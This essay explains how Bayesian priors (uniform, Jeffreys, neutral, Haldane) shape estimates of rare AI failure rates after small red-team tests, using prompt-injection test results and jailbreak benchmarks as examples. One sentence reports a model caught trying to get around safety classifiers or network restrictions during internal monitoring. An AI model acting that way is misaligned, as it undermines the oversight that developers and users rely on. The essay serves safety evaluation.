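# Choosing priors to estimate rare AI failure rates from small red-team tests

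## What does a test with no failures show about a rare failure?

Red-teaming means attacking an AI model to find out whether it will do something harmful. Testers write or collect hostile prompts, run the model on them and score each result. Developers publish the number of failures when they release the model, and for a well-defended model that number is often zero or close to it. Users may then run the same model millions of times, and the practical question is how often they will encounter the failure. Statisticians working on surgery and drug safety faced the same problem of estimating a small probability from a small sample long before red-teaming of language models began.

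Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports a typical test with no failures. The test covered prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or document, hoping an AI agent will obey them. Professional red-teamers supplied attacks for 129 browser scenarios, with 10 attempts at each. With the strongest safeguards on, no attack succeeded. The card gives the success rate as 0%, with no uncertainty interval, and the news site The Decoder ran the headline *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. We can calculate whether 129 scenarios without a successful attack support that headline.

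### Trials, rates and priors

A trial is one scored attempt, which may be a sampled response, a conversation or a run of an agent. The failure rate, p, is the probability that one trial, drawn in a stated way, ends in the harmful output or action that the testers are looking for. The sampling frame is the population of prompts, users or attacks that supplies the trials, and p applies only to that population. The same model could fail one time in ten against expert attackers and one time in a million in ordinary use. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues that a harm rate is not a property of the model, because changing the attack procedure or the scoring rule changes the rate without changing the model.

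An estimate can also mislead if it counts the wrong unit as a trial. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2, which reported that 4 of 328 held-out prompts drew a response more harmful than a fixed refusal. Counting each prompt as one trial gives a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But the testers sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and the card does not include the number of harmful responses among them. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate the failure rate per response, which is the rate users care about because they receive individual responses.

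If the trials are independent random draws from the frame, each passes with probability 1-p, so all n pass with probability (1-p)^n. This probability of the observed results, as a function of p, is the likelihood for a zero-failure test. With 500 trials, it is 0.7% if the true failure rate is 1 in 100 and 61% if the true rate is 1 in 1,000. Red-team prompts often are not independent random draws, because people choose them and many share a template.

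The likelihood is the probability of the test results given a failure rate p. To infer p from the results, a Bayesian analysis also needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for p before the test. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the total probability is 1, gives the posterior, which is the distribution for p after the test.

The standard priors for a failure rate p are Beta distributions. Beta(a,b) has a density proportional to p^(a-1)(1-p)^(b-1) and a mean of a/(a+b). The likelihood of y failures in n trials is proportional to p^y(1-p)^(n-y), so multiplying it by the prior adds the exponents and gives a Beta(a+y, b+n-y) posterior. The parameters therefore act as pseudo-counts, adding a imaginary failures and b imaginary passes to the real ones. For example, a Beta(1,9) prior is equivalent to one failure in ten trials. After 20 trials with no failures,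 the posterior is Beta(1,29), and the mean falls from 10% to 3.3%.

Pseudo-counts need not be whole numbers, and they can dominate the result. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback consider an established contrast agent that causes a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has such a reaction. Suppose a doctor expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and was 95% sure that its rate was below 0.75%. A Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior fits those beliefs and is equivalent to 0.042 reactions in 28 patients. After the 167 patients without a reaction, the posterior mean is 0.022%, and p has a 95% probability of being below 0.11%. The 95% upper limit calculated from the 167 patients alone is 1.8%, about sixteen times higher.

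The patient data contributed little to that 0.11%. At the old agent's known rate, a group of 167 patients would have no reactions 78% of the time, so seeing none is roughly what one would expect if nothing had improved.

### The exact bound and the rule of three

The 1.8% comes from a method that needs no prior. Ask how large p could be before a clean test became surprising, and let "surprising" mean a probability of 5%. Setting (1-p)^n = 0.05 and solving for p gives

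p = 1 - 0.05^(1/n).

This is the exact 95% upper bound from the Clopper-Pearson interval, which dates from 1934, for a test with no failures. If the true rate were above the bound, a test with no failures would happen less than one time in twenty. This describes how often the procedure gives a bound that is too low. It is not a 95% probability that p is below the bound, because calculating that probability requires a prior.

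Taking logarithms gives n ln(1-p) = ln 0.05, which is about -3. For small p, ln(1-p) is very close to -p, so p is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this shortcut, the "rule of three", for samples above 30. They were addressing surgeons, some of whom were then claiming zero mortality, or even zero complications, for their series of keyhole operations. In drug safety, *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes regulatory guidance for companies to apply the rule to side effects that never appeared in a trial. It notes the paradox that the rule can assign an unseen side effect a higher frequency than it really has. This is unavoidable because the limit depends only on n. A drug that harms nobody and a drug that harms one patient in a thousand get the same limit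 if no harm appears in small trials of the same size.

If a red-team test finds 0 failures in 500 trials, the exact 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 1 - 0.05^(1/500), or 0.60%. The rule of three also gives 0.60%. At this confidence level, the test can't rule out a rate of almost six failures per thousand uses, which would be alarming for most serious harms.

Smaller tests show much less. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran AI agents repeatedly on office tasks and counted the runs that did damage. For one model, several tasks had no damage in 8 runs, and the 95% intervals for their damage rates extend to 36.9%. These intervals are two-sided, with 2.5% in each tail; the one-sided 95% upper bound is 31%. On another task in the same set, 4 of 16 runs did damage. A task with a true damage rate of one in four would have no damage in eight runs about 10% of the time, so with this many tasks,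 a few of those with no observed damage may well be dangerous.

In the browser test, attackers broke Claude Opus 5 in none of the 129 scenarios, which gives an upper bound of 2.3% on the failure rate. Counting all 1,290 attempts would lower the bound to 0.23%, but the ten attempts at each scenario are not independent. Under the same safeguards, attackers broke the previous model, Claude Opus 4.8, in one of the 129 scenarios. A model with a true rate of exactly 1 in 129 would show no broken scenarios 37% of the time, so the drop from one to none is almost no evidence that the failure rate fell. The safeguards clearly work well, since without them attackers broke Opus 5 in 11 to 15 scenarios, depending on its settings.

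### How often an unsafe model passes

Kaur calls it false certification when a model with a nonzero failure rate completes a test with no failures. The probability of this is the same likelihood, (1-p)^n. At a true rate of 1 in 1,000, the 313 prompts of StrongREJECT, a public set of harmful requests, produce no failures 73.1% of the time. The 520 prompts of AdvBench, another widely used set, produce none 59.4% of the time. Lowering this probability below 5% takes about 3,000 trials, and lowering it below 1% takes about 4,600.

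None of the eight suites in Kaur's audit is that large. They range from 250 to 2,100 items. The largest is a multiple-choice quiz on safety knowledge, and the smallest checks whether models refuse harmless requests, so neither directly tests for harmful behavior. Even with 2,100 items, a model that fails once in 1,000 trials on average has a 12% chance of showing no failures.

Kaur does not conclude that the suites are worthless, and the numbers support this. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, a test needs only 299 prompts to keep the chance of false certification below 5%, and seven of the eight suites are big enough. The problem is confined to rare failures, and it gets worse quickly as they become rarer. The table gives (1-p)^n for a range of true failure rates, along with the number of failures each rate would produce in ten million uses.

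| True failure rate | Failures expected in 10 million uses | Chance that 500 trials show none | Chance that 2,100 trials show none | Chance that 100,000 trials show none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 100,000 | 0.7% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 | 60.6% | 12.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 95.1% | 81.1% | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 36.8% |
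| 1 in 1,000,000 | 10 | 99.95% | 99.8% | 90.5% |

The column for 500 trials is nearly flat from 1 in 10,000 downwards, which is the main weakness of a clean result. Evidence favours one hypothesis over another only to the extent that it is more probable under the first. Someone who thinks rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 are equally likely, and then sees 500 clean trials, should raise the probability of the rarer rate from 50% to 62%. If the choice is between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, the same result should raise it only to 51%. Kaur makes a similar calculation for a developer who claims to have halved a harm rate. With 520 clean prompts, the evidence favours 0.5% over 1% by a factor of about 14, but 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only 1.3.

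### From the test to the deployment

Such rates matter because many people use the models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) compares evaluation sets of hundreds to thousands of queries with deployed models that process billions a day. It stresses that this difference in scale is enough to hide failures even when the test prompts come from the same distribution as real use. At one failure per million uses, ten million uses would produce about ten failures, while 500 trials would almost surely show none. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives ChatGPT's volume in mid-2025, and at that volume one failure per million messages would mean about 2,500 failures a day.

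*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that models have failures this rare. The researchers gave five small open-weight models the 313 StrongREJECT prompts without any jailbreak. They first generated one answer per prompt, always taking the model's most likely next word, and then sampled 10,000 answers per prompt. Olmo-3-7B gave a harmful answer to 0.3% of the prompts (one prompt) on the single pass, and at least one harmful answer to 17.9% of them across the 10,000 samples. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 1.6% to 74.0%.

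Some of that rise may come from errors by the automated judge that scored the answers. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would mark 63% of prompts as broken. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge's error rate is lower than that, unless the rate differs between models, so most of the rise for Llama is probably real. These models are also much weaker than frontier models. But Anthropic's monitoring of Opus 5 inside the company also caught it trying to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A 500-trial test would miss a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 0.01% in 95% of cases.

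Larger tests help, but they can still miss very rare failures. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model in place of the old one. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, but OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. OpenAI also warns that a million samples would probably miss a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations. The likelihood gives a 90% chance of missing such a failure.

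Testers can also get more information from each prompt than a pass or a fail. Angell and colleagues sample from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweight the answers, which lets them estimate probabilities around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. Jones and colleagues measure each prompt's probability of drawing out the bad behaviour and extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. However, reweighting requires access to the model's internals, and extrapolation requires an assumption about the shape of the tail beyond the data.

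A tester who has only 500 pass-or-fail scores has neither option. The scores put the failure rate below 0.6%, but the rates that matter in deployment can be thousands of times smaller, and over most of that range the scores provide little evidence for one value over another. In a Bayesian analysis, any estimate more precise than the bound must get its extra precision from the prior.

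## What makes a prior noninformative, and why are there several?

A Bayesian analysis needs a prior even when testers have no firm opinion about the failure rate or want to keep their opinion out of a published number. A noninformative prior comes from a general rule meant to add as little information as possible. Statisticians have proposed several such rules since the eighteenth century, and these rules give different priors for a failure rate. The four best-known priors all have the form Beta(a,a), with equal pseudo-counts for failures and passes. The value of a is 1 for the uniform prior, 1/2 for the Jeffreys prior, 1/3 for Kerman's neutral prior and 0 for Haldane's prior.

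### The uniform prior

The oldest candidate treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Thomas Bayes argued for it in *An Essay Towards Solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* (1763) with a thought experiment. Someone throws a ball onto a level table and draws a line through the point where it stops, then throws n more balls and counts how many stop on one side of the line. The line's position represents the unknown p. All n+1 balls land at random, so the first ball is equally likely to take any place in their order across the table, and every count from 0 to n is therefore equally likely. Bayes thought the same was true of an event about which we know nothing, since we have no reason to expect one count rather than another.

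The argument is about counts, which people can observe, and it fully determines the prior. If every count from 0 to n is equally likely for every n, then the chance that all n trials end in failure must always be 1/(n+1), and only the uniform distribution for p has that property. Bayes still seems to have had doubts. According to *Reference prior for the binomial likelihood*, a section of the textbook *Bayesian Statistics: An Introduction*, they may partly explain why his essay appeared only after his death.

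Pierre-Simon Laplace, who used the same prior in 1774, relied on the simpler principle of indifference, which says that if all we know about a quantity is its possible values, we should spread the probability evenly over them. But the result depends on which quantity we pick. Someone who is ignorant about p is presumably also ignorant about any function of p, but a prior that is flat for one is usually not flat for the other. *Prior distributions*, a chapter of *The BUGS Book* on Bayesian software, gives the example of a biased coin. A uniform prior on the chance of heads implies a prior on the chance of two heads in a row that is concentrated near zero.

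The same thing happens with chatbots. Suppose responses fail independently with probability p, so that a conversation of ten responses contains at least one failure with probability q = 1-(1-p)^10. Two testers who both say they know nothing about the failure rate might choose different uniform priors, one on p and the other on q. The first is then 93% sure that more than half of all conversations contain a failure, while the second is only 50% sure.

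### Deriving the Jeffreys prior

Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and statistician, wanted a rule that gives the same answer on any scale. The rule uses the Fisher information, which measures how sharply the log of the likelihood curves as the parameter changes. For a single trial, let y be 1 if the trial ends in failure and 0 if it passes. The log-likelihood is

y ln p + (1-y) ln(1-p).

Differentiating twice with respect to p gives

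-y/p^2 - (1-y)/(1-p)^2.

The Fisher information is the average of this with the sign reversed. Since y equals 1 with probability p and 0 with probability 1-p, the average is

p/p^2 + (1-p)/(1-p)^2 = 1/p + 1/(1-p) = 1/(p(1-p)).

With n independent trials the information is n times as large, but n is a constant and drops out when we rescale the prior to a total of 1. Jeffreys's rule makes the prior density proportional to the square root of the information, which is

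p^(-1/2) (1-p)^(-1/2).

The Jeffreys prior for a failure rate p is proportional to p^(-1/2)(1-p)^(-1/2), which makes it a Beta(1/2,1/2) distribution. Its density is lowest at p = 50% and rises without limit as p approaches 0 or 1.

The Jeffreys density is inversely proportional to the standard error of an observed rate, which is the square root of p(1-p)/n. In a test of 500 trials, the standard error is 2.2 percentage points if the true rate is 50%, and 0.14 points if it is 0.1%. The test can distinguish smaller differences between rates near zero, so the prior puts more density there.

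To see what invariance means, take the odds of failure, o = p/(1-p). One way to get a prior for the odds is to convert the prior for p. Here p(1-p) equals o/(1+o)^2, so the density p^(-1/2)(1-p)^(-1/2) becomes (1+o)/√o. Changing the variable also requires multiplying by dp/do, which is 1/(1+o)^2. The result is proportional to

1/(√o (1+o)).

Another way is to apply Jeffreys's rule directly to the odds. The log-likelihood in terms of the odds is y ln o - ln(1+o), and the same steps as before give a Fisher information of 1/(o(1+o)^2). Its square root is 1/(√o (1+o)), the same result as the conversion gave. The two methods agree on any scale, because changing the scale multiplies a probability density by a conversion factor and the Fisher information by the square of that factor. The square root of the Fisher information is therefore multiplied by the same factor as the density.

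The uniform prior fails this check. A uniform prior on p implies a density of 1/(1+o)^2 for the odds o, but a uniform prior set directly on the odds would have a constant density.

The invariance of Jeffreys's rule applies to renaming the parameter of a fixed experiment, not to changing the experiment. If testers score whole ten-response conversations instead of single responses, the rule gives Beta(1/2,1/2) for q, the failure rate per conversation. That prior implies an 80% probability that the failure rate per response is above 1%. The probability would be 94% if they scored single responses.

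The prior can also depend on the rule for stopping the test. *Reference Analysis* (Bernardo, 2005) defines a reference prior as one that maximises the missing information about the parameter, meaning the information that repeating the experiment could supply. If the number of trials is fixed in advance, this gives the Jeffreys prior. If testing continues until a set number of failures has occurred, it gives a density proportional to p^(-1)(1-p)^(-1/2), where p is the failure rate. So a team that planned 500 attacks and a team that planned to stop at the first failure should use different priors, even if both record one failure, on attack 500. That would be absurd if the prior described the teams' beliefs about the model, but Bernardo does not offer reference priors as beliefs, and he agrees that real beliefs should not depend on the design.

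Jeffreys does not seem to have been especially attached to the prior named after him. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008), a commentary on his main book, finds little argument in that book for preferring it to the uniform prior.

### Haldane's prior and the neutral prior

The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane published a prior for the rates of rare events in 1932. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015) point out in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test* that Jeffreys had derived it eight months earlier. The prior's density is proportional to 1/(p(1-p)), which corresponds to Beta(0,0). It adds no imaginary failures or passes, so the posterior mean equals the observed rate.

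Haldane's prior is flat in the log-odds, ln(p/(1-p)). For small rates, it gives every factor of ten the same weight, so rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000 count as much as rates between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. This makes it an appealing way to express ignorance about a failure rate's order of magnitude. The physicist E. T. Jaynes also argued for this prior, by requiring that it stay the same under a group of transformations. *A Noninformative Prior on a Space of Distribution Functions* (2017) notes that only Haldane's prior meets this requirement.

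But there are infinitely many factors of ten between 1% and zero, so the total weight is infinite. Statisticians call such a prior improper. An improper prior can still produce a valid posterior, and this one does once the data include at least one failure and one pass. If the test finds no failures, however, the posterior density is proportional to (1-p)^(n-1)/p, and its total is still infinite because of the values of p near zero. In that case the prior, although meant for rare events, gives no posterior distribution and therefore no 95% upper bound.

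Using a tiny positive a instead of zero does not solve the problem. *Approximation of improper priors* (2013) describes two limits that Beta(a,a) can approach as a shrinks. One is Haldane's prior, which Jeffreys rejected as too extreme. The other puts half the probability on p = 0 and half on p = 1, so that the event either never happens or always happens. Jaynes's example was a chemical that may or may not dissolve in water, where one trial nearly settles the matter. But a language model samples its answers at random, so one harmless answer is weak evidence that it will never give a harmful one.

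Kerman (2011), in *Neutral noninformative and informative conjugate beta and gamma prior distributions*, starts from the posterior instead. Kerman, a statistician at the drug company Novartis, wanted a default under which the true rate is about equally likely to be above or below the observed one. The median of a Beta(a,b) distribution is approximately (a-1/3)/(a+b-2/3). After y failures in n trials, a Beta(a,a) prior therefore gives a posterior median of about

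(y + a - 1/3) / (n + 2(a - 1/3)),

and setting a = 1/3 reduces this to y/n. With one failure in 40 trials, the neutral prior gives a 51% probability that the true rate is above 1 in 40, compared with 37% for Haldane's prior, 57% for Jeffreys and 73% for the uniform.

Kerman presents the even split as an appealing compromise but does not claim it is ideal. It is impossible in a zero-failure test, because the observed rate is 0 and the true rate cannot be below it. Kerman writes that the posterior quantiles are then "essentially arbitrary" unless we regard the prior as informative.

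Frank Tuyl, Richard Gerlach and Kerrie Mengersen instead defend the uniform prior for zero counts. They object that priors with a below 1, especially far below 1, have too much influence on the posterior. These priors have infinite density at p = 0, the value that a clean test favours most. In *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions* (2009), they add that among the common noninformative priors, only the uniform and one due to Arnold Zellner agree with the rule of three. With a uniform prior, the 95% upper bound after n clean trials equals the exact frequentist bound for n+1 clean trials. In *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model* (2017), Tuyl extends the defence to outcomes with more than two categories and credits Jeffreys with proposing the uniform prior for such outcomes.

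Agreement with the rule of three is convenient for anyone who wants Bayesian and frequentist reports to match, but it is a weaker argument about p itself, because the rule is not a claim about which rates are probable. Kerman attributes the uniform prior's cautious estimates to the weight it puts around 50%, which pulls every posterior quantile upwards.

Whether a prior is flat depends on the scale. *Tutorial for Bayesian forensic likelihood ratio* (2013) shows that the uniform prior is flat in p, the Jeffreys prior is flat in arcsin(2p-1), and Haldane's is flat in the log-odds. Every continuous prior is flat on some scale, so flatness can't settle which prior to use without a reason to prefer one scale.

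### What the priors imply before any data

The table shows how much probability each prior assigns to failure rates above various thresholds. It omits Haldane's prior, which integrates to infinity and so can't assign probabilities. The last column comes from the prior predictive distribution, which is the distribution of test results that the prior implies.

| Prior | p above 50% | p above 1% | p above 0.1% | p above 0.01% | Chance that 500 trials show no failures |
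|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, Beta(1,1) | 50% | 99% | 99.9% | 99.99% | 0.2% |
| Jeffreys, Beta(1/2,1/2) | 50% | 93.6% | 98.0% | 99.4% | 2.5% |
| Neutral, Beta(1/3,1/3) | 50% | 87.8% | 94.3% | 97.4% | 6.4% |

Anyone who took the Jeffreys and uniform priors literally would expect an average of 250 failures in 500 trials and would be very surprised to see none. Most developers of a well-defended model would not be surprised by a test with no failures, but would suspect a bug in the test if half of the attacks succeeded. The Jeffreys prior assigns a probability of 0.6% to a failure rate below 1 in 10,000, and the uniform prior assigns 0.01%.

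Winkler and colleagues' main objection is that a prior symmetric around 50% cannot describe an event that everyone knows to be rare. In their view, a little thought about the problem is enough to reject such a prior. In their example of a new contrast agent, no doctor would think the rate is as likely to be above 50% as below it. They also argue that an analysis can't count as objective when different schools choose different noninformative priors and get very different results.

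Haldane would have agreed with much of this. In the 1932 paper that introduced the Haldane prior, he wrote that "in almost all scientific problems we have a rough idea" of the prior from similar populations, as quoted by Etz and Wagenmakers. His example was the proportion of females in a large human population, which nobody expects to fall outside 40% to 60%.

The usual defence is that these objections treat the prior as a belief. For Bernardo, reference priors are "merely technical devices" for deriving posteriors, and only the posteriors can be interpreted as probabilities. Bernardo borrows a comparison with jurors, whom courts choose from people with no connection to the case so that the testimony will outweigh their earlier opinions. Scientists can compare their own posterior with the reference one to see how much their opinions influenced their conclusion.

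Kerman similarly argues that a default prior has to give consistent answers whether the analyst counts failures or passes, so it must be symmetric, with two equal parameters. Kerman accepts that a symmetric prior is no longer the best choice once the analyst knows that the rate should be around 1 in 1,000, but notes that an informative prior may be controversial in drug safety. The same concern applies when an AI developer reports on its own model, because a favourable prior would lower the published failure rate.

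I think the defence succeeds against the most striking part of the objection.

The prior puts half its probability on failure rates above 50%, but 500 clean trials are so improbable at those rates that almost none of that probability remains in the posterior. Even three clean trials reduce the probability of a rate above 50% to only 2% under Kerman's neutral prior.

The shape of the prior near zero is harder to justify. For small p, a Beta(a,a) density is proportional to p^(a-1), so each tenfold range of rates gets 1/10^a of the probability of the range above it. The uniform prior makes rates between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 a tenth as probable as rates between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. The ratio is about a third under Jeffreys and a little under half under the neutral prior, while Haldane's prior gives the two ranges equal weight. A test of 500 trials with no failures barely distinguishes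 between these ranges, so the ratios are almost the same in the posterior.

Bernardo's standard of judging a prior by its posterior is reasonable, but it relies on data strong enough to dominate the prior, and 500 clean trials are too few to do that for very rare failures. *Prior distributions* advises that if the choice of vague prior affects the answer, the data are probably insufficient for a robust conclusion on their own, and the analyst should not try to be noninformative.

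## How much do noninformative priors disagree when failures are few?

If a test records no failures, the priors give estimates that differ by the same factor whether the testers run 500 trials or 5 million. The common claim that enough data will make the prior irrelevant is true of tests that record many failures.

### Why more trials do not settle it

After y failures in n trials, a Beta(a,a) prior gives a posterior density proportional to

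p^(a+y-1) (1-p)^(a+n-y-1).

If p is small and n is large, the second factor is close to e^(-np), by the same approximation that gives the rule of three. The density is then proportional to p^(a+y-1) e^(-np), which is a Gamma(a+y, n) distribution. Its shape depends only on a+y, and n sets only the scale, so doubling the number of trials without seeing another failure halves the mean and every percentile. The prior affects the shape through a, and trials without failures don't change the shape.

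If a test of n trials produces no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 3.00/n under the uniform prior, 1.92/n under the Jeffreys prior and 1.47/n under the neutral prior, Beta(1/3,1/3). Kerman rounds the last figure up to a "rule of three halves". To report a bound of one in a million, a team needs about 3 million trials without a failure under the uniform prior and about 1.5 million under the neutral prior.

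The table gives the 95% upper bound as a multiple of 1/n, for tests with different numbers of failures.

| Failures recorded | Haldane | Neutral | Jeffreys | Uniform | Uniform bound divided by Jeffreys bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 1.47 | 1.92 | 3.00 | 1.56 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 3.61 | 3.91 | 4.74 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 15.7 | 16.1 | 16.3 | 17.0 | 1.04 |
| 100 | 117.0 | 117.4 | 117.5 | 118.1 | 1.00 |

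The priors give increasingly similar estimates as failures accumulate, because a becomes small relative to y. In *The First Positive*, Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000) give the example of a medical screening test with 100 false positives in 1.3 million uses, where any reasonable prior would lead to almost the same estimate. They add that a very accurate test for a rare condition may take a long time to build up that much experience. Red-teamers testing a well-defended model may likewise take a long time to see enough failures for the priors to agree.

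The upper bound is also the part of the posterior where the priors differ least. After a test with no failures, the posterior median is 0.69/n under the uniform prior, 0.23/n under Jeffreys and 0.10/n under the neutral prior, a sevenfold range. The 5th percentile is almost 600 times higher under the uniform prior than under the neutral prior.

After a single failure, the priors can be compared, but they still disagree. With one failure in 40 trials, the probability that the true rate is above the observed one ranges from 37% under Haldane's prior to 73% under the uniform prior. With one failure in 40 million trials, it would still range from 37% to 74%. Under the uniform prior, this probability rises further above 50% as the test gets larger. Kerman reports only 59% for one failure in three trials.

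The choice of prior also changes the predicted result of repeating the test. After n clean trials, the chance that another n trials are all clean is 50% under the uniform prior, 71% under Jeffreys and 79% under the neutral prior, when n is large. Tuyl and colleagues warn against reading the rule of three as a 95% limit of three failures in a second test of equal size. The rule limits the average number of failures, and the actual number varies around that average. Under the uniform prior, the chance of at most three failures in the second test is just under 94%, so they propose a "Rule of Four" for counts. Under the Jeffreys prior, the 95% limit is two failures.

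Testers could check these predictions against the results of repeated tests. If nearly all models that pass one 500-trial test also pass a second one drawn the same way, all three priors are too pessimistic about such models.

More trials shrink the absolute gap between the priors' bounds. The uniform and Jeffreys bounds differ by about 0.2 percentage points after 500 clean trials, and by about 2 in 10 million after 5 million. Under every prior in the table that gives a posterior, 500 clean trials are enough to conclude that p is below 1%. The choice of prior matters when the rate of interest is near or below 1/n, as it usually is for models with millions of users.

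### Ten million uses after 500 clean trials

The next table gives the full results for 0 failures in 500 trials. The last column shows the expected number of failures in ten million uses, which is the posterior mean times ten million.

| Prior | Mean of p | Median of p | 95% upper bound | Probability that p is above 1 in a million | Failures expected in 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
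| Uniform | 0.20% | 0.14% | 0.60% | 99.95% | 19,900 |
| Jeffreys | 0.10% | 0.045% | 0.38% | 97.5% | 10,000 |
| Neutral | 0.067% | 0.019% | 0.29% | 91.1% | 6,700 |

If the model's true failure rate is 1 in 10 million, it will almost certainly pass the test. The Jeffreys analysis will then give a 97.5% probability that the rate is at least ten times its true value. Under that analysis, the expected number of failures in ten million uses is about 10,000, when the true expected number is one. The probability of no failures in ten million uses is only 0.7% under the Jeffreys prior and 0.005% under the uniform prior.

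This confidence comes from the prior, not the test. Before any trials, the Jeffreys prior already gives a 99.94% probability that p is above one in a million. The 500 clean trials reduce that probability only slightly, because they barely distinguish between rates this low.

Two-sided intervals have the same problem. After 500 clean trials, the 95% interval under the uniform prior, with 2.5% in each tail, starts at about 1 in 20,000. If the true rate is lower, no result from 500 trials gives an interval that contains it. Kerman gives this cut-off as 0.025/n for n trials under the uniform prior. Under the Jeffreys prior, the cut-off for 500 trials is about 1 in a million.

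The alarm may be right, since a model that passes 500 trials can still fail more than once in a million uses, but the analyst would have raised it for any model that passed. *Inferring the success parameter p of a binomial model from small samples* makes this point about physics. A physicist who looks for a very rare process and finds no events would be "highly embarrassed" to report 50% confidence that p is above 0.013, yet a uniform prior can lead to that result. The paper suggests instead a prior that gives equal probability to each factor of ten between a lower and an upper limit.

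*Some Bayesian Perspectives on Clinical Trials* (2026) calls priors "misinformative" if they make enormous treatment effects likely. Drugs that reach the final phase of trials typically change absolute risks by a few percentage points, but independent uniform priors on the risks in a trial's two arms give an 81% probability that those risks differ by more than ten points.

The choice between noninformative priors can also reverse a decision. Suppose long use has shown that a deployed model fails in 0.15% of trials, and its proposed replacement has passed all 500 of its trials. The replacement's posterior mean failure rate is 0.20% under the uniform prior and 0.10% under the Jeffreys prior. A developer who compares expected failures would therefore keep the old model under the uniform prior but switch under the Jeffreys prior.

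### Priors that reassure too much

Making *a* smaller eventually produces the opposite error. Beta(0.01, 0.01) adds only a hundredth of an imaginary failure and a hundredth of an imaginary pass, so by that measure it contains much less information than the Jeffreys prior. Yet after ten clean trials, it gives a 90% probability that p is below one in a million and an 84% probability that p is below one in a billion.

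With no failures in ten trials, a Beta(0.01, 0.01) prior gives a 95% upper bound of 0.035% on the failure rate. The exact frequentist bound is 26%, and Winkler and colleagues give 23.8% for the uniform prior. They also point out that the bound under a Beta(a, a) prior approaches zero as a shrinks. An analyst could therefore get almost any low bound from these ten trials while calling the prior noninformative.

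The prior's density near zero causes this. Beta(0.01,0.01) puts almost half of its probability extremely close to p = 0 and almost half extremely close to p = 1. One trial without a failure removes most of the probability near p = 1, and nearly all of what remains is close to p = 0.

With a Beta(a,a) prior and y failures in n trials, the posterior mean is (a+y)/(n+2a). Observing one failure instead of none therefore doubles the mean under the uniform prior, triples it under Jeffreys, and multiplies it by 101 under Beta(0.01,0.01). An estimate this sensitive to a single failure is not a safe basis for a claim about rare failures.

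A prior that looks informative can cause the same problem. *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary* (2024) considers someone who expects a rate of about 1 in 1,000 and chooses a Beta prior with that mean and a total weight of ten observations, which is Beta(0.01, 9.99). This prior is almost the same as the posterior from Beta(0.01, 0.01) after ten clean trials. Although its mean is 1 in 1,000, it gives about a 90% probability that p is below one in a million.

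The paper finds that when the true rate is 1 in 1,000, intervals from this prior contain it only about 10% of the time. With 100 trials, for example, the interval covers the true rate only if at least one failure occurs, which has a 9.5% chance. Otherwise, the whole interval is too low. The interval is usually misleading even though the prior's mean is correct, because the prior is so skewed that most of its probability lies far from the mean.

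### How often the Jeffreys bound is too low

Frequentists judge a bound by its coverage, which is the share of tests in which the bound is above the true rate. A 95% bound should have coverage of at least 95%, whatever the true rate is.

After 500 clean trials, the Jeffreys bound is 0.38%. If the true rate is just above 0.38%, a clean test gives a bound that is too low, and the probability of a clean test is (1-0.0038)^500, or about 15%. So the 95% bound has only about 85% coverage at that rate. The neutral prior's bound is 0.29%, and for true rates just above that, it is too low about 23% of the time. For rates just above the uniform prior's bound, that bound is too low 5.03% of the time, almost exactly the nominal 5%.

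If the true rate is below 0.38%, the Jeffreys bound can't be too low, because 0.38% is the bound after zero failures and any failures raise it. Just above 0.38%, the bound misses whenever a test is clean. The chance of a miss then falls as clean tests become rarer, reaching 5% at a true rate of 0.60%. The chance jumps again each time the true rate passes the bound for the next failure count. It is about 10% just above 0.78%, the bound for one failure, and the later peaks are lower. The misses are smallest where they are most frequent, and a bound of 0.38% does little harm if the true rate is 0.39%. Predicting 10,000 failures from a model that will produce one seems to me a much larger error.

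The Jeffreys upper bound is least reliable when a test finds no failures. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) recommends the Jeffreys interval as one of two for samples of up to 40. But it finds that the interval's coverage drops sharply when the true failure rate is near zero, because the upper limit is too small when no failures are observed. The paper proposes using the exact frequentist upper limit in that case. For 30 trials without a failure, this raises the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval from 8.0% to 11.6%.

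Under their repair, the upper limit therefore comes from the Jeffreys prior only when the test finds at least one failure. Their favourable results for average coverage under the Jeffreys prior are also of limited use here, because they average evenly over all rates from 0 to 1, and rates below 1% make up only 1% of that range.

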